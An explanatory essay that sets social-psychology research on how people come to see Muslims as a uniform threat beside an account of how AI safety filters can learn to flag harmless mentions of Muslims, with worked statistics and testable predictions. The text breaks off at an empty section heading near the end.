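# Islamophobia's stereotype of a single dangerous group, compared with AI safety filters that flag whole populations

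## The stereotype, the filter and the question

Islamophobia is prejudice against Muslims for being Muslim, often a belief that they are all alike and dangerous. Social psychologists have studied for decades how people come to hold such beliefs about large and varied minorities. Companies that run chatbots, social networks and payment services now use safety filters, which automatically block, refuse or flag content that looks harmful. These filters sometimes flag harmless people from the same minorities because of their religion, language, name or origin.

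Both the stereotype and the filter can put people who have done nothing wrong under suspicion because of a group. Whether the two errors share more than this is an open question. If they do, what psychologists know about the stereotype should predict which harmless people a filter will flag, and remedies that work on people might also work on filters. But a person who fears Muslims has feelings and motives, while a filter may produce its scores without either.

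### A single bloc

According to *Racialization of public discourse* (Sufi and Yasmin, 2022), Alain Quellien used the French word *islamophobie* in 1910 to criticise how colonial administrators treated their Muslim subjects, and Edward Said took it up in English in 1985. The word entered British politics in 1997 with *Islamophobia*, a report by a commission that the Runnymede Trust, a race equality think tank, had set up the year before.

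The commission contrasted "closed" and "open" views of Islam on eight points and equated Islamophobia with the closed ones. The first closed view was of Islam as a "single monolithic bloc, static and unresponsive to new realities", and the matching open view was of a religion with internal differences, debates and development. A later closed view was of Islam as violent, threatening and supportive of terrorism. A person can hold either idea without the other. They may think Muslims are all alike and harmless, or may fear a particular armed movement without generalising to anyone else. The harm comes from combining them, because once someone sees the whole group as both uniform and dangerous, nothing an individual Muslim does or fails to do counts as evidence.

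Pollsters have since begun to measure this combination. *Islamophobia*, a guide from the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding (ISPU), an American research organisation, includes an Islamophobia Index that scores people from 0 to 100 on how far they agree with five statements about "most Muslims" in the United States: that they are more prone to violence than others, discriminate against women, are hostile to the country, are less civilised, and are partly responsible for violence by other Muslims. The last statement expresses collective blame, which means holding a whole group responsible for what some of its members did. ISPU's analysts chose the five statements because earlier research had linked such beliefs to support for policies like the surveillance of mosques.

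Any generalization about "most Muslims" draws on a population of about 2 billion people in 2020, or 26% of the world, by the Pew Research Center's count as given in India TV's *Islam tops global religious growth charts* (2025). Only about a fifth of them live in the Middle East and North Africa, the region most people associate with Islam. Hackett (2025), in *Islam was the world's fastest-growing religion from 2010 to 2020*, lists the four largest national populations as those of Indonesia (239 million), Pakistan (227 million), India (213 million) and Bangladesh (151 million), and Muslims form the majority in 53 countries and territories. Muslims within one country can be just as varied. ISPU reports that 28% of American Muslims identify as Black, 24% as Asian, 20% as white and 12% as Arab. This variety makes it very unlikely that being Muslim alone reveals much about what one person intends,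 although variety of nationality and race doesn't prove variety of opinion.

### What the word covers

Many people who accept all of this still object to the word "Islamophobia". They argue that Islam is a system of beliefs, which anyone may criticise, and that a term that puts "Islam" next to "phobia" makes the critic look like a bigot. The commission's own list gave them some grounds, because six of its eight points concern views of the religion and only the last two mention hostility to Muslims or discrimination against them.

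Elahi and Khan (2017) conceded part of the point in *Islamophobia*, the trust's twentieth-anniversary report. They wrote that they did not object to criticism of a religion, but thought the argument over ideas had drawn attention away from people who lose jobs or suffer attacks. Their new short definition of Islamophobia was "anti-Muslim racism". The longer one, adapted from the United Nations definition of racism, covers any distinction, exclusion or restriction that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing the equal enjoyment of rights by Muslims or people taken for Muslims.

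In *Differentiating Islamophobia*, Imhoff and Recker (2012) tested whether prejudice against Muslims and criticism of Islam are separate attitudes. They wrote one set of questionnaire items for what they called Islamoprejudice, based on the Runnymede definition, and another for secular critique of Islam. Across two studies, people who scored high on Islamoprejudice tended to score high on explicit and implicit prejudice, right-wing authoritarianism (a readiness to submit to authority and punish those who deviate) and social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy among groups). Secular critique did not correlate with any measure of prejudice, and people who scored high on it were on average less religious and less authoritarian. The Islamoprejudice scale predicted opposition to a hotly debated new mosque better than any other scale.

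This is a good answer to the claim that the two views are the same, but it is less help in judging a single remark. The scales were "mostly independent or only moderately related", so some people hold both views, and a sentence attacking Islamic law could come from someone with either view. A filter that is given only the sentence has the same difficulty telling them apart.

Other critics find the word "Islamophobia" too weak. ISPU's guide lists several complaints: "phobia" makes racism sound like a mental illness, people usually picture the victim as an immigrant, which leaves out Black American Muslims, and the term suggests that learning about Islam would solve the problem.

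Official bodies have not agreed on a term either. The United Nations has had a Special Envoy to Combat Islamophobia since May 2025, while the Council of Europe campaigns against "anti-Muslim hatred". The UK government's *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility*, published on 9 March 2026, replaces "Islamophobia" with "anti-Muslim hostility" and has no legal force. One of its three parts closely describes the stereotype. It covers treating Muslims as "a collective group defined by fixed and negative characteristics", whatever their actual opinions or actions, but counts this as hostility only where the person intends to encourage hatred. The accompanying text protects criticism and ridicule of Islam.

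Humanists UK (2026) welcomed the definition and credited the independent working group that had advised ministers on it with protecting people while leaving the religion open to criticism. Evangelical Times' *Government publishes controversial 'Islamophobia' definition, to the dismay of free speech supporters* (2026) reported fears that it would still hinder such criticism. Javed (2026), in *'Anti-Muslim hostility' definition falls short, say senior Muslim figures*, reported that the Islamophobia Response Unit and other groups rejected it because it rests on intent and hostility instead of racism. Jeraj (2026), in *No anti-Muslim hostility tsar six months after government pledge*, contacted the ten National Health Service trusts and ten local councils with the highest proportions of Muslims in their areas, and found that three of the trusts and one of the councils had adopted it. That September,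 the post of special representative, who was to oversee the work, was still vacant.

Whether a definition requires intent matters a great deal for filters. Suppose a bank's software flags Muslim customers far too often, though nobody at the bank intended it. The British definition doesn't cover this case, because it includes only intentional discrimination. The 2017 definition does, because it includes the words "or effect". British equality law can also cover it. According to the government's notes, a policy that applies to everyone in the same way may still discriminate indirectly if it puts one protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Only a test of effects can be applied to a filter without first deciding whether software can intend anything.

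### Hostile attribution

Psychologists call the step from "one of them" to "up to something" hostile attribution, which means reading an ambiguous or harmless act as intended to harm. The idea came from research on children that had nothing to do with religion. In 1980 Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo showed photographs of people to aggressive boys aged 10 to 16 and found a subgroup who consistently saw hostility in them, even when the pictures were ambiguous or benign. The same year, Kenneth Dodge reported that schoolchildren rejected by their classmates were much more likely than others to assume that a possible accident was deliberate.

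In a typical test, a child watches a short video in which a girl opens a door and knocks over another child's tower of toys. The researcher then asks whether the girl was trying to be mean, which the video leaves unclear. A child who answers "mean" for many such scenes has a high level of the bias. Early studies gave mixed results on how strongly the bias is associated with aggression, but more than a hundred have since found an association. Dodge and others think the error occurs mainly when the child interprets social information, after perceiving the event accurately enough and before choosing a response.

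Applying the idea of hostile attribution bias to Muslims, or to any group, extends the original research and requires a different comparison. In the original studies, many children watch the same video, and some see more malice in it than others. Testing for prejudice against an out-group, a group the perceiver does not belong to, means comparing how one perceiver judges the same act by people from different groups. A boy who suspects everyone equally has a hostile attribution bias but no prejudice against an out-group. The extended idea therefore has to be tested with experiments on how people judge members of other groups, because the childhood studies do not make that comparison.

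A safety filter that flags too many requests of every kind isn't necessarily biased against one group. To show that it treats requests as malicious because of the group involved, a tester has to keep the request the same and change only the group. This is called a matched-pair test.

### How a misuse classifier works

The most common kind of safety filter is a misuse classifier, a model that scores how likely a request, an answer or a whole account is to involve harmful use. Its makers start with a written policy on what counts as harmful and a large set of examples. People, or another model working from the policy, label each example harmful or harmless. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until it gives high scores to examples labelled harmful and low scores to the rest. It can then score text that nobody has labelled.

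The score, say between 0 and 1, has no effect until the operator picks a threshold, perhaps 0.7, and an action for scores above it. The system may block the message, have the chatbot decline, send the case to a human reviewer or suspend the account. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent requests. Chatbots also refuse requests without any separate score that an outsider could inspect, though this behavior too comes largely from training on examples.

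Two kinds of mistake follow. A false positive is a harmless case that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it lets through. Take an invented filter that has judged 1,000 requests:

| Requests | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless, no mention of Muslims | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Harmless, mentioning Muslims | 25 | 75 | 100 |

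The filter misses 10 of the 100 harmful requests, a false negative rate of 10%. It flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, which gives a false positive rate of 5%, and a company might well be content with that. But the rate is 2.5% for harmless requests that do not mention Muslims and 25% for those that do. The overall figure hides a tenfold difference, because most harmless requests are about something else. (A third of everything the filter flags is harmless, too, and that share grows quickly when real misuse is rarer than in this example.)

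A single threshold for everybody can produce this result if the word "Muslim" raises scores. The cause may be misgeneralisation, in which a classifier learns a rule that fits its training examples but fails on the cases it meets in use. If most of the training texts that mention Muslims are abuse or threats, the rule "mentions Muslims, therefore harmful" is fairly accurate on those texts, but it fails when somebody asks for the opening hours of a mosque. The same counts can also arise if the people who labelled the examples marked innocent mentions of Muslims as harmful, in which case the classifier has generalised well from bad labels. The table doesn't show which fault is responsible, and the two need different repairs.

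### How a group reaches the filter

The invented table counts requests that mention Muslims, but a group can also enter a filter's input in other ways. Suppose a user asks how much cash a traveller may carry across a border. If the question is about pilgrims to Mecca, the text mentions the group, and the user could be a Muslim, a travel agent or a Christian student of theology. If the question is about travellers in general, the input may still include a stated identity, because the user said earlier in the conversation that they are Muslim, or an assigned one, because a profile or a researcher's test script describes them that way. If religion appears nowhere, the account may still carry the name Mohammed, the message may be in Urdu, or the connection may come from Karachi. These features are proxies, which stand in for membership of a group without naming it.

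Who is harmed depends on what triggers the filter. A filter that reacts to mentions burdens anyone who writes about Muslims, including people reporting anti-Muslim abuse. If the trigger is a stated identity, users can avoid it by keeping quiet about their faith, but having to do so is itself a harm. A proxy for that identity is harder to hide and often wrong. Elahi and Khan note that British agencies long used the census categories "Pakistani" and "Bangladeshi" as proxies for "Muslim", although the two groups made up only 55% of British Muslims by 2017. People who judge by appearance also mistake non-Muslims for Muslims. Almost 4,500 recorded hate crimes targeted Muslims in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, a count that includes victims wrongly assumed to be Muslim, according to Reuters' *UK sets new definition of anti-Muslim hostility* (2026). Testing how a filter responds to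 mentions of Muslims therefore doesn't show how it responds to names, and a filter that handles the word "Muslim" fairly may still react to Arabic.

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system and how. Here it means a specific route by which a filter harms the people it screens. A usable threat model specifies the input signal, how it changes the score, the action that follows and what the person loses. For example, "The name on an account raises its fraud score, the bank's software freezes the account, and the customer can't pay the rent" is a threat model, and someone with access to the software could test each link. "AI is biased against Muslims" is too vague to test in this way.

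In ISPU's poll of spring 2025, 63% of American Muslims reported religious discrimination in the past year, and 49% of those who did named social media companies among the sources, for instance through removed posts or closed accounts. The poll recorded these experiences but not why they happened. A classifier may have removed some of the posts, while other removals may have come from a human moderator or a flood of complaints by hostile users, and some of the posts may have broken the rules. Among people of other faiths who reported discrimination, 46% of Jews and 24% of Protestants named social media companies, so the problem on these platforms doesn't seem peculiar to Muslims.

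## How people come to see a varied minority as one threat

The belief that Muslims are all alike and dangerous combines several judgements. Psychologists have mostly studied these one at a time, with different participants and often with groups unrelated to Islam. In a plausible sequence, people first link a group to bad acts and see its members as alike, then blame their character and read threats into what they do, and finally hold all of them responsible. This sequence is pieced together from separate experiments, and a real person may skip steps or take them in a different order.

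### A rare group and a rare act

In 1976 David Hamilton and Robert Gifford tested whether people could come to think worse of a minority that they had no reason to dislike and that behaved no worse than anyone else. Participants read short sentences, each describing something that a member of "group A" or "group B" had done. The letters stood for nobody in particular. Brown (1995), in *Prejudice*, a textbook, reproduces the counts:

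| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable acts shown | 18 | 9 |
| Undesirable acts shown | 8 | 4 |
| Desirable acts, as recalled | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Undesirable acts, as recalled | 5.8 | 6.2 |

In one experiment, group B was half the size of group A, and bad acts were less than half as common as good ones. The two groups behaved equally well, since 8 of A's 26 acts and 4 of B's 13 were bad, or 31% for each. When participants later recalled which group had done what, they placed the good acts fairly accurately but attributed about two of A's bad acts to B. As a result, they remembered 39% of B's acts as bad, against 25% of A's. Psychologists call a false link like this one, between group B and bad behavior, an illusory correlation.

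Hamilton and Gifford proposed that people notice and remember rare things more readily, and that a bad act by a member of a minority is rare in two ways, because both the act and the group are uncommon. Brown extends the idea to a mostly white country, where people would remember an assault by a Black man more readily than the same assault by a white man. A terrorist attack by a Muslim in a country with few Muslims would also be rare in both ways. The same mechanism can also favor a minority. In a second experiment, Hamilton and Gifford made the good acts rare, and participants gave the smaller group too much credit.

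Other researchers doubted that attention played any part. Klaus Fiedler argued in 1991 that the effect arises statistically from uneven numbers. A learner with an imperfect memory has 26 sentences from which to notice that group A is mostly good, but only 13 for group B, so the impression of B stays closer to an even split. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone starts out expecting half good and half bad, as firmly as if they had already read ten sentences. The estimated share of bad acts is then (8 + 5) / (26 + 10), or 36%, for group A, and (4 + 5) / (13 + 10), or 39%, for group B. Group B comes out worse even though the learner followed the same rule for both groups and gave no extra weight to anything rare.

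Fiedler supported the argument with an experiment in which some combinations of group and act never occurred. Participants still overestimated how often they had seen these combinations, which can't have stood out because they never appeared. In 1993, Craig McGarty and colleagues showed participants no sentences before the test. All these participants knew was either that group A would come up twice as often as group B, or that good acts by group A would make up half of the total. When asked to assign acts to groups, these participants produced an illusory correlation at least as large as the usual one. McGarty argued that people try to make the labels mean something, guess that "group A is good", and then exaggerate the difference between the groups.

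When researchers tracked judgements of two invented groups as participants saw more examples, the illusion was absent at first, appeared after some training and later weakened. This gives some support to the view that the illusion comes from too little evidence, over the view that it comes from striking events, which should stay striking.

If Hamilton and Gifford were right that the error arises because rare events grab people's attention, we can learn little from it about safety filters, since a classifier has no attention of that kind. If Fiedler was right, any learner, human or software, may make the same mistake when working from a small and uneven sample. The evidence leans towards Fiedler or McGarty, but human motives still play a part. When Mark Schaller and Anne Maass assigned participants to one of the two groups before the task, the participants were less likely to form an illusory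 correlation that reflected badly on their own group.

People also pick up beliefs about groups without counting anything. In 1933, 84% of the Princeton students in a well-known survey called Black people superstitious and 75% called them lazy. By 1967 these shares had fallen to 13% and 26%, but many other stereotypes in the survey had survived for over thirty years, and Brown thinks families, schools and the media are the most plausible carriers. (Some of the fall may also reflect what students were willing to write down.)

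The stereotype of Muslims probably spreads in the same way. *American Muslims' Anger and Sadness about In-group Social Image* (Rodriguez Mosquera, Khan and Selya, 2017) describes earlier research in which American university students were asked what they knew or had heard about Muslims, and the most common answer was terrorism. Few of those students can have learned the association from Muslims they knew. A filter can likewise learn word associations from text. The paper's own survey of 205 American Muslims found that they were well aware of the stereotype. Asked how far American society sees Muslims as "frightening", on a scale from 1 to 7, women gave an average of 5.58 and men 5.34.

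### Members of other groups look alike

Someone who thinks a group is slightly worse on average may still expect its members to differ. Out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of an out-group as more alike than members of one's own group, weakens that expectation. In one of the first experiments on it, published by George Quattrone and Edward Jones in 1980, participants learned how one member of a group had behaved and predicted what other members would do. According to a review by Chappe and Brauer (2008), *Les stéréotypes et la variabilité perçue dans les groupes*, participants tended to generalise from that person to the whole group, especially when the group was not their own.

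Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart followed in 1982 with four experiments. Dixon (2017) describes the third in *Key Study*. Park and Rothbart recruited 90 women from three sororities at the University of Oregon, choosing sororities that were close together and had similar values. Each woman rated the three houses on ten characteristics, including how studious, well dressed and wealthy their members were and how much they partied. She then rated how similar the members of each house were to one another. In all three houses, the women saw more variety among their own members than outsiders did.

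Each house was both an in-group and an out-group, so insiders and outsiders judged the same women, and they reached different answers. If researchers had questioned only one house, its members might have called the others uniform because the others really were. The design can't show who was closer to the truth, since the insiders may have exaggerated their own variety. All three groups also thought the eight characteristics they considered favourable were more typical of themselves than of the other houses.

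Brian Mullen and Li-Tze Hu pooled many such studies in 1989 and found a statistically significant but small effect. It was larger for real, lasting groups than for groups invented in a laboratory.

Even a small effect of this kind can do harm, because it influences how people judge both individuals and the whole group. Chappe and Brauer cite research showing that the more uniform people think a group is, the more readily they apply its stereotype to a single member and extend one member's behaviour to the whole group. A person who thinks Muslims are much alike is therefore more likely to suspect a Muslim stranger because of the stereotype, and to think worse of Muslims generally after reading about one Muslim bomber.

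In a field study that Brown describes, David Hamilton and George Bishop interviewed white residents of Connecticut neighbourhoods into which a new family had recently moved. The residents were more likely to mention the newcomers if the new family was Black. Yet after a month only 11% knew the surname of a new Black family, compared with 60% for a new white family.

A simple explanation for the Connecticut result is that people know fewer members of other groups. If a group is evenly split between two opinions, someone who knows two of its members has a 1 in 2 chance of meeting only one opinion, while someone who knows ten has a chance of about 1 in 500. Small samples usually understate how varied a group is, so even a person who reasoned well from their own acquaintances would tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own group.

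But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Jones and colleagues studied university clubs and found no association between how many members of a club people knew and how varied they thought it was. The effect also appears in anonymous laboratory groups, where participants know almost nothing about either side. Park and Rothbart proposed instead that people store information about a group as a whole separately from information about individuals. In their account, people judge an out-group mainly from their general impression of it, but when judging their own group they also recall particular people, including themselves.

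In some studies, people saw their own group as more uniform than other groups, so Devos, Comby and Deschamps (1996) gave this pattern and its opposite equal space in their review, *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability*. In 1977 Walter Stephan found that Black, white and Chicano schoolchildren in the American South-West all drew finer distinctions within the other two groups than within their own. Ten years later, Bernd Simon and Rupert Brown assigned people to invented groups of different sizes. Those placed in a minority saw their own group as more uniform and identified with it more strongly. Simon and Brown concluded that members of a minority unite when their identity feels threatened.

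Chappe and Brauer reviewed the evidence and found almost no support for a view many psychologists had come to accept, that a group's size or status changes how strongly its members see other groups as more uniform than their own. Several studies failed to reproduce the earlier finding that minorities reverse this pattern and see their own group as more uniform. Some researchers found that high-status groups see out-groups as especially uniform, but others found the opposite, with young Black Americans showing the effect more strongly than young white Americans. Studies of men and women produced three incompatible results. Brauer (2001) had already argued that most of the earlier designs could not properly test the idea.

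Groups may really differ in how varied their members are. Guinote and colleagues (2002) had groups with more and less power interact and judge each other, then asked observers to rate them, including some who did not know which groups held power. Members of the powerful groups appeared to vary more in their behavior. So when people see a powerless group as uniform, they may partly be describing how its members behave in that situation. This finding is about behavior in a laboratory and gives no reason to think that 2 billion Muslims share an intention. *They're All the Same!* (Rubin and Badea, 2012) lists four influences on how varied a group looks: the perceiver's own membership, the group's real variability, its social position, and how strongly people think the group has a trait on average.

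Explanations based on group membership, such as people uniting with their own group or remembering themselves as one of its members, give no reason to expect the error in software, because a filter belongs to no group. The small-sample explanation does give a reason to expect it if a filter has learned about some groups from fewer or less varied examples than others.

### Blaming character and explaining away kindness

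A bad act changes what people think of the person who did it only if they attribute it to that person. People often explain what someone did by their character when circumstances would explain it just as well, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In 1979 Thomas Pettigrew extended the idea to groups, calling it the "ultimate attribution error". He proposed that people blame a bad act on character when it is done by a member of another group and on circumstances when it is done by a member of their own, and that they do the reverse for good acts.

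Pettigrew also proposed four ways people dismiss a good act by an out-group member. Suppose a Muslim neighbour returns a lost wallet, with the money inside, to a man who distrusts Muslims. The man may decide that this neighbour is an exception. He may put the act down to luck or a special advantage, such as the neighbour being rich enough not to need the money. He may think the neighbour was making an unusual effort to look good, or had little choice because other people were watching. In each case, he can accept that the act was kind and keep his opinion of Muslims.

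Pettigrew's proposal had little evidence behind it at first. He relied on three earlier studies, including one in which Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi asked Hindus in southern India to explain the behaviour of Hindus and Muslims. In 1990 Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies and found only limited support for the theory. People explained good acts by character more often, and bad acts less often, when the actor belonged to their own group. They also tended to attribute an out-group's failures to lack of ability and explain away its successes, and they preferred explanations of group differences that flattered their own side. Of these tendencies, explaining away success is the one that would preserve a stereotype when most of the people it describes are harmless.

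### Reading a threat into an act

In all the attribution studies, participants knew what had happened and disagreed about why. In hostile attribution, people interpret the act itself differently. Birt Duncan tested this in 1976 with a matched-pair study of an ambiguous shove, and white participants judged the shove more violent when the person who shoved was Black. Pettigrew also used this finding as evidence, since the two errors are closely related and people who see a shove as violent are more inclined to explain it by the person's character.

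The best-known experiment on seeing Muslims as a threat uses a video game. Unkelbach, Forgas and Denson (2008), in *The turban effect*, recruited 66 students at the University of New South Wales in Australia and told them to shoot people who carried a gun and spare everyone else. The targets were edited photographs of 16 prison inmates, eight men and eight women. Each person appeared both bareheaded and in a turban or hijab, holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a coffee mug. Targets appeared on the balconies of an apartment building, and players had 800 milliseconds to respond. Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed target and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed target and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one, so the scoring favored shooting when in doubt.

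The researchers left out seven students who were too slow on more than a fifth of the trials, and analysed the other 59. They used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". The first, d′, is zero for someone who can't tell guns from mugs and rises with skill. It was 1.82 for bareheaded targets and 1.73 for targets in headgear, so players were slightly worse at telling what a person in headgear was holding. The second, β, is 1 for someone with no bias for or against shooting and falls below 1 as they become readier to shoot. It was 0.94 for bareheaded targets and 0.87 for those in headgear. Players were biased towards shooting at both kinds of target, as the points encouraged, but more so when the target looked Muslim to them.

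A standard formula converts these figures into approximate error rates. With averages like these, players would shoot about 19% of unarmed people (those holding a mug or a bottle) who were bareheaded and 22% of those in headgear. They would shoot about 83% of armed targets in either case. The conversion is rough because it treats the averages as if they came from one typical player. The effect of headgear is therefore small, and nearly all of it is in how often players shoot unarmed people.

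Before the game, the researchers also gave the students insulting, neutral or pleasant feedback from an invented partner to put them in different moods. Angry students were somewhat more likely to shoot at any target, though the difference fell short of statistical significance. It was the happy students who shot selectively at people in headgear. Unkelbach and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people in a good mood rely more on ready-made ideas and look less closely at what is in front of them. If they are right, a stereotype can change what someone does without any anger at that moment, which makes the comparison with software a little less strange. The students may still have had negative attitudes to Muslims.

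There are several reasons to be cautious about this experiment. The researchers could not tell whether their players were reacting to Muslims or to the image of a terrorist, "a person with a turban holding a gun", although the similar results for women in hijabs suggested they were reacting to Muslims. The turban is also a poor proxy for being Muslim, because many men who wear turbans are Sikhs. And mistaking a mug for a gun in under a second is different from misjudging a message whose purpose is unclear. A later experiment with 84 participants used turbans, balaclavas and bare heads on white and Middle Eastern targets, and found that neither race nor headgear affected how accurately people decided to shoot.

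*Thinking about Arabs and Muslims makes Americans shoot faster* avoided the headgear problem by keeping the target the same and changing what players were thinking about. Americans who had been led to think about Arabs or Muslims were quicker to shoot an armed target whose appearance was ambiguous. Shooting was the correct response, so reacting faster is weaker evidence of harm than making a mistake. The result does suggest that thinking about a group can affect a decision even when the person being judged stays the same.

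### Blaming the whole group

In November 2015, attackers in Paris killed 130 people. Within weeks, Bruneau, Kteily and Falk asked Americans how responsible "Muslims in general" were for the attacks, on a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). For *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (2018), they recruited 200 non-Muslims through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 193 who passed an attention check. Half of them were Christian and a third were atheist or agnostic.

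The average answer was 35.65. Any answer well above zero is remarkable, because the question concerned around a quarter of the world's population, almost none of whom could have known about the attacks. But the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34.84, nearly as large as the average. The average therefore does not show that a typical American holds Muslims about one third responsible. Mechanical Turk workers are also not a representative sample of Americans.

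People who blamed Muslims more also felt more prejudice towards them and were readier to describe them with words such as "savage" and "barbaric". They were more supportive of policies such as a ban on new mosques and more willing to sign petitions against Muslims. When asked to divide money between two ways of preventing terrorism, they gave a larger share to surveillance and policing in Muslim communities and a smaller share to libraries and schools. Answers about "French Muslims" showed a similar pattern.

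Study 1 can't establish whether blame leads to prejudice or whether people who already dislike Muslims use an attack to justify their dislike. The same paper also reports tests of ways to reduce the blame, which are relevant to this question.

People blame a group more readily when it looks like a single unit. Pereira and van Prooijen (2018), in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, tested this in three experiments, none of which involved Muslims. In the first, 203 people read about a group of teenagers at a summer camp. Two of them, whom nobody could identify, had broken windows and stolen from the supermarket in the nearby village. Some participants read that the teenagers were strangers grouped at random by the organisers, and others that they were friends from one sports team. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far the whole group should suffer punishments such as community service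 or being sent home. The average was 4.20 for the strangers and 4.78 for the team, compared with 5.57 for a single teenager who had acted alone.

In the second experiment, 62 Dutch students in a laboratory each watched an actor make a rude gesture behind the experimenter's back. When the actor was alone, support for punishing him averaged 2.52. When he sat with two others who dressed casually and behaved like strangers, support for punishing all three averaged 1.71. But when the three wore matching field-hockey sweaters and greeted each other as friends, it averaged 2.46, statistically no different from the figure for the lone actor, even though the other two had done nothing. A third experiment also found more support for punishing close groups (4.78) than loose ones (4.33).

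A more charitable reading of the summer camp result is that punishing all the friends from one team may seem less unfair than punishing strangers, because the friends might well know who broke the windows and keep quiet about it. But this reasoning fails for a religion with followers in nearly every country, because a Muslim accountant in Jakarta knows no more about a plot in Paris than a Christian one does. Someone who sees Islam as a single bloc may reason as though the Muslim accountant did know more.

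### Five predictions for filters

If misuse classifiers and other safety filters go wrong in the way people do, the following errors should appear when researchers test them:

1. An identity term alone raises the score. Adding the word "Muslim" to a harmless sentence should make a filter more likely to flag it, even though the word changes nothing about what the writer wants. If "Christian" or "Buddhist" raises the score just as much, the filter is reacting to religion in general, which would be a different fault.

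2. The same request looks worse from a member of the group. A question about moving money abroad should get a higher score, or more refusals, when the user says they are Muslim or has a name that suggests it. This is the counterpart of Duncan's shove.

3. Differences within the group are lost. A filter should be worse at telling harmless from harmful texts when both concern Muslims. It might, for instance, give similar scores to a sermon against violence and a speech in favour of it, while separating the same pair easily if the speakers were Christian. The lower d′ for people in headgear is a small human example.

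4. One member's offence raises suspicion of the rest. After an attack, or after a company bans one account for real misuse, scores should rise for other people who share only a religion, a name or a place of origin with the offender. People who share a specific plan or a payment trail with the offender don't count as evidence here, because suspecting them may be reasonable.

5. Harmless cases fail to correct the error. Even after a filter has processed thousands of innocent messages from Muslims, it should go on flagging them too often. The evidence from people is mixed on this point. Those who explain away good behaviour can meet any number of kind neighbours without changing their minds, but the illusory correlation between invented groups and bad acts weakened as participants saw more examples. A filter would need some way of losing or discounting its harmless cases to behave like the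 first kind of person, and it might do so simply because nobody records them as mistakes.

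## How a filter learns to treat a group's name as a sign of harm

The first prediction is that adding the word "Muslim" to a harmless sentence makes a filter more likely to flag it. This can happen without anyone disliking Muslims, if the word appears more often in the harmful training examples than in the harmless ones. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a filter that only counts words.

### Counting words

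Suppose a company trains a filter on 10,000 comments, and its reviewers have labelled 1,000 of them harmful. The word "Muslim" appears in 200:

| Training comments | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "Muslim" | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Do not contain it | 880 | 8,920 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The word appears in 12% of the harmful comments and 0.89% of the harmless ones, making it 13.5 times as common in the harmful ones. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple design long used to catch spam, uses that ratio as the word's weight. It starts with the odds that any comment is harmful and multiplies them by the ratio for each word in the comment. A word like "kill" probably has a ratio above 1, which raises the odds, while "recipe" probably has a ratio below 1, which lowers them.

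A harmless sentence that would score 5% without the word "Muslim" has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 13.5 gives odds of 13.5 to 19, which is a probability of 13.5 / (13.5 + 19), or about 42%. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter would still let this sentence through. But it would flag a sentence that mentions Muslims if its other words alone would score at least 15%, whereas a sentence that doesn't mention them has to reach 70%.

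The design is "naive" because it assumes that, within harmful comments and within harmless ones, each word appears independently of the others. In practice, related words tend to appear together. Suppose "Islam" appeared in the same 200 comments as "Muslim". The second word would add no information, but the filter would multiply by 13.5 again, and a harmless sentence containing both words would score about 91%. This would most affect people who write about the religion at length, because they use many such words together.

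The filter learns a link between Muslims and harm that exists in its training data, where 60% of the comments that mention Muslims are labelled "harmful". In the experiments on illusory correlation, by contrast, people remembered a link between a group and bad acts that was absent from the sentences they had read. The filter misgeneralises because the training comments are a poor guide to the text it later classifies. People seldom name their own religion when they ask for a recipe or complain about a train, so most harmless comments by Muslims don't contain the word "Muslim", while someone abusing Muslims usually has to name them.

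Bad labels make this worse. If 30 of the 120 comments labelled harmful were harmless, correcting them would lower the ratio to about 7.6 and the example sentence's score from 42% to 29%. The corrected score would still be nearly six times the original 5%, so better labelling would solve only part of the problem in this example.

### Models that use context

Newer filters adjust all their weights together instead of multiplying a fixed ratio for each word. They can divide the weight between overlapping words, so that "Islam" and "Muslim" no longer count twice. They can also give weight to other features that explain the labels better. If all 120 harmful comments about Muslims contained a threat or a slur, and none of the harmless ones did, a filter could label all 200 correctly without giving the group's name any weight.

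But some abuse contains no threat or slur, as in "we all know what Muslims are like". If 20 of the 120 harmful comments were like this, then 20 of the 100 comments that mention Muslims without a threat or slur would be harmful. The name would still help the model predict the label, unless comments about other subjects were harmful just as often when they contained no threat or slur.

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text before anyone trains them as filters, and they represent a word differently depending on the words around it. "Muslim" in a sentence about a neighbour bringing soup therefore needn't have the same effect as it does in a threat. A model like this can learn to label attacks on Muslims as harmful without labelling mere mentions of them that way. Whether it does depends on the examples, because training rewards correct labels, and the model may keep a shortcut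 that gets most of them right.

Some filters now consider a harmless explanation before classifying a request. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces one called LR-Guard, built on a language model from Meta. LR-Guard works out the most plausible harmless interpretation of a request, then the most plausible harmful one, and compares the two. If someone asked how much cash Muslim pilgrims may take across a border, it might compare a family preparing for Mecca with a smuggler looking for cover, possibilities that a filter that only counts words can't represent.

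LR-Guard learned this by imitating a slower model that writes out its reasoning. When the slower model's verdict disagreed with the label in the training data, Islam and colleagues followed the label. Human or machine labellers therefore still decide which interpretation the filter should choose. If they marked innocent mentions of Muslims as unsafe, a filter like this could learn to choose the harmful interpretation whenever Muslims were mentioned, and its reasoning might still look careful.

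### Findings from 2018 and 2021

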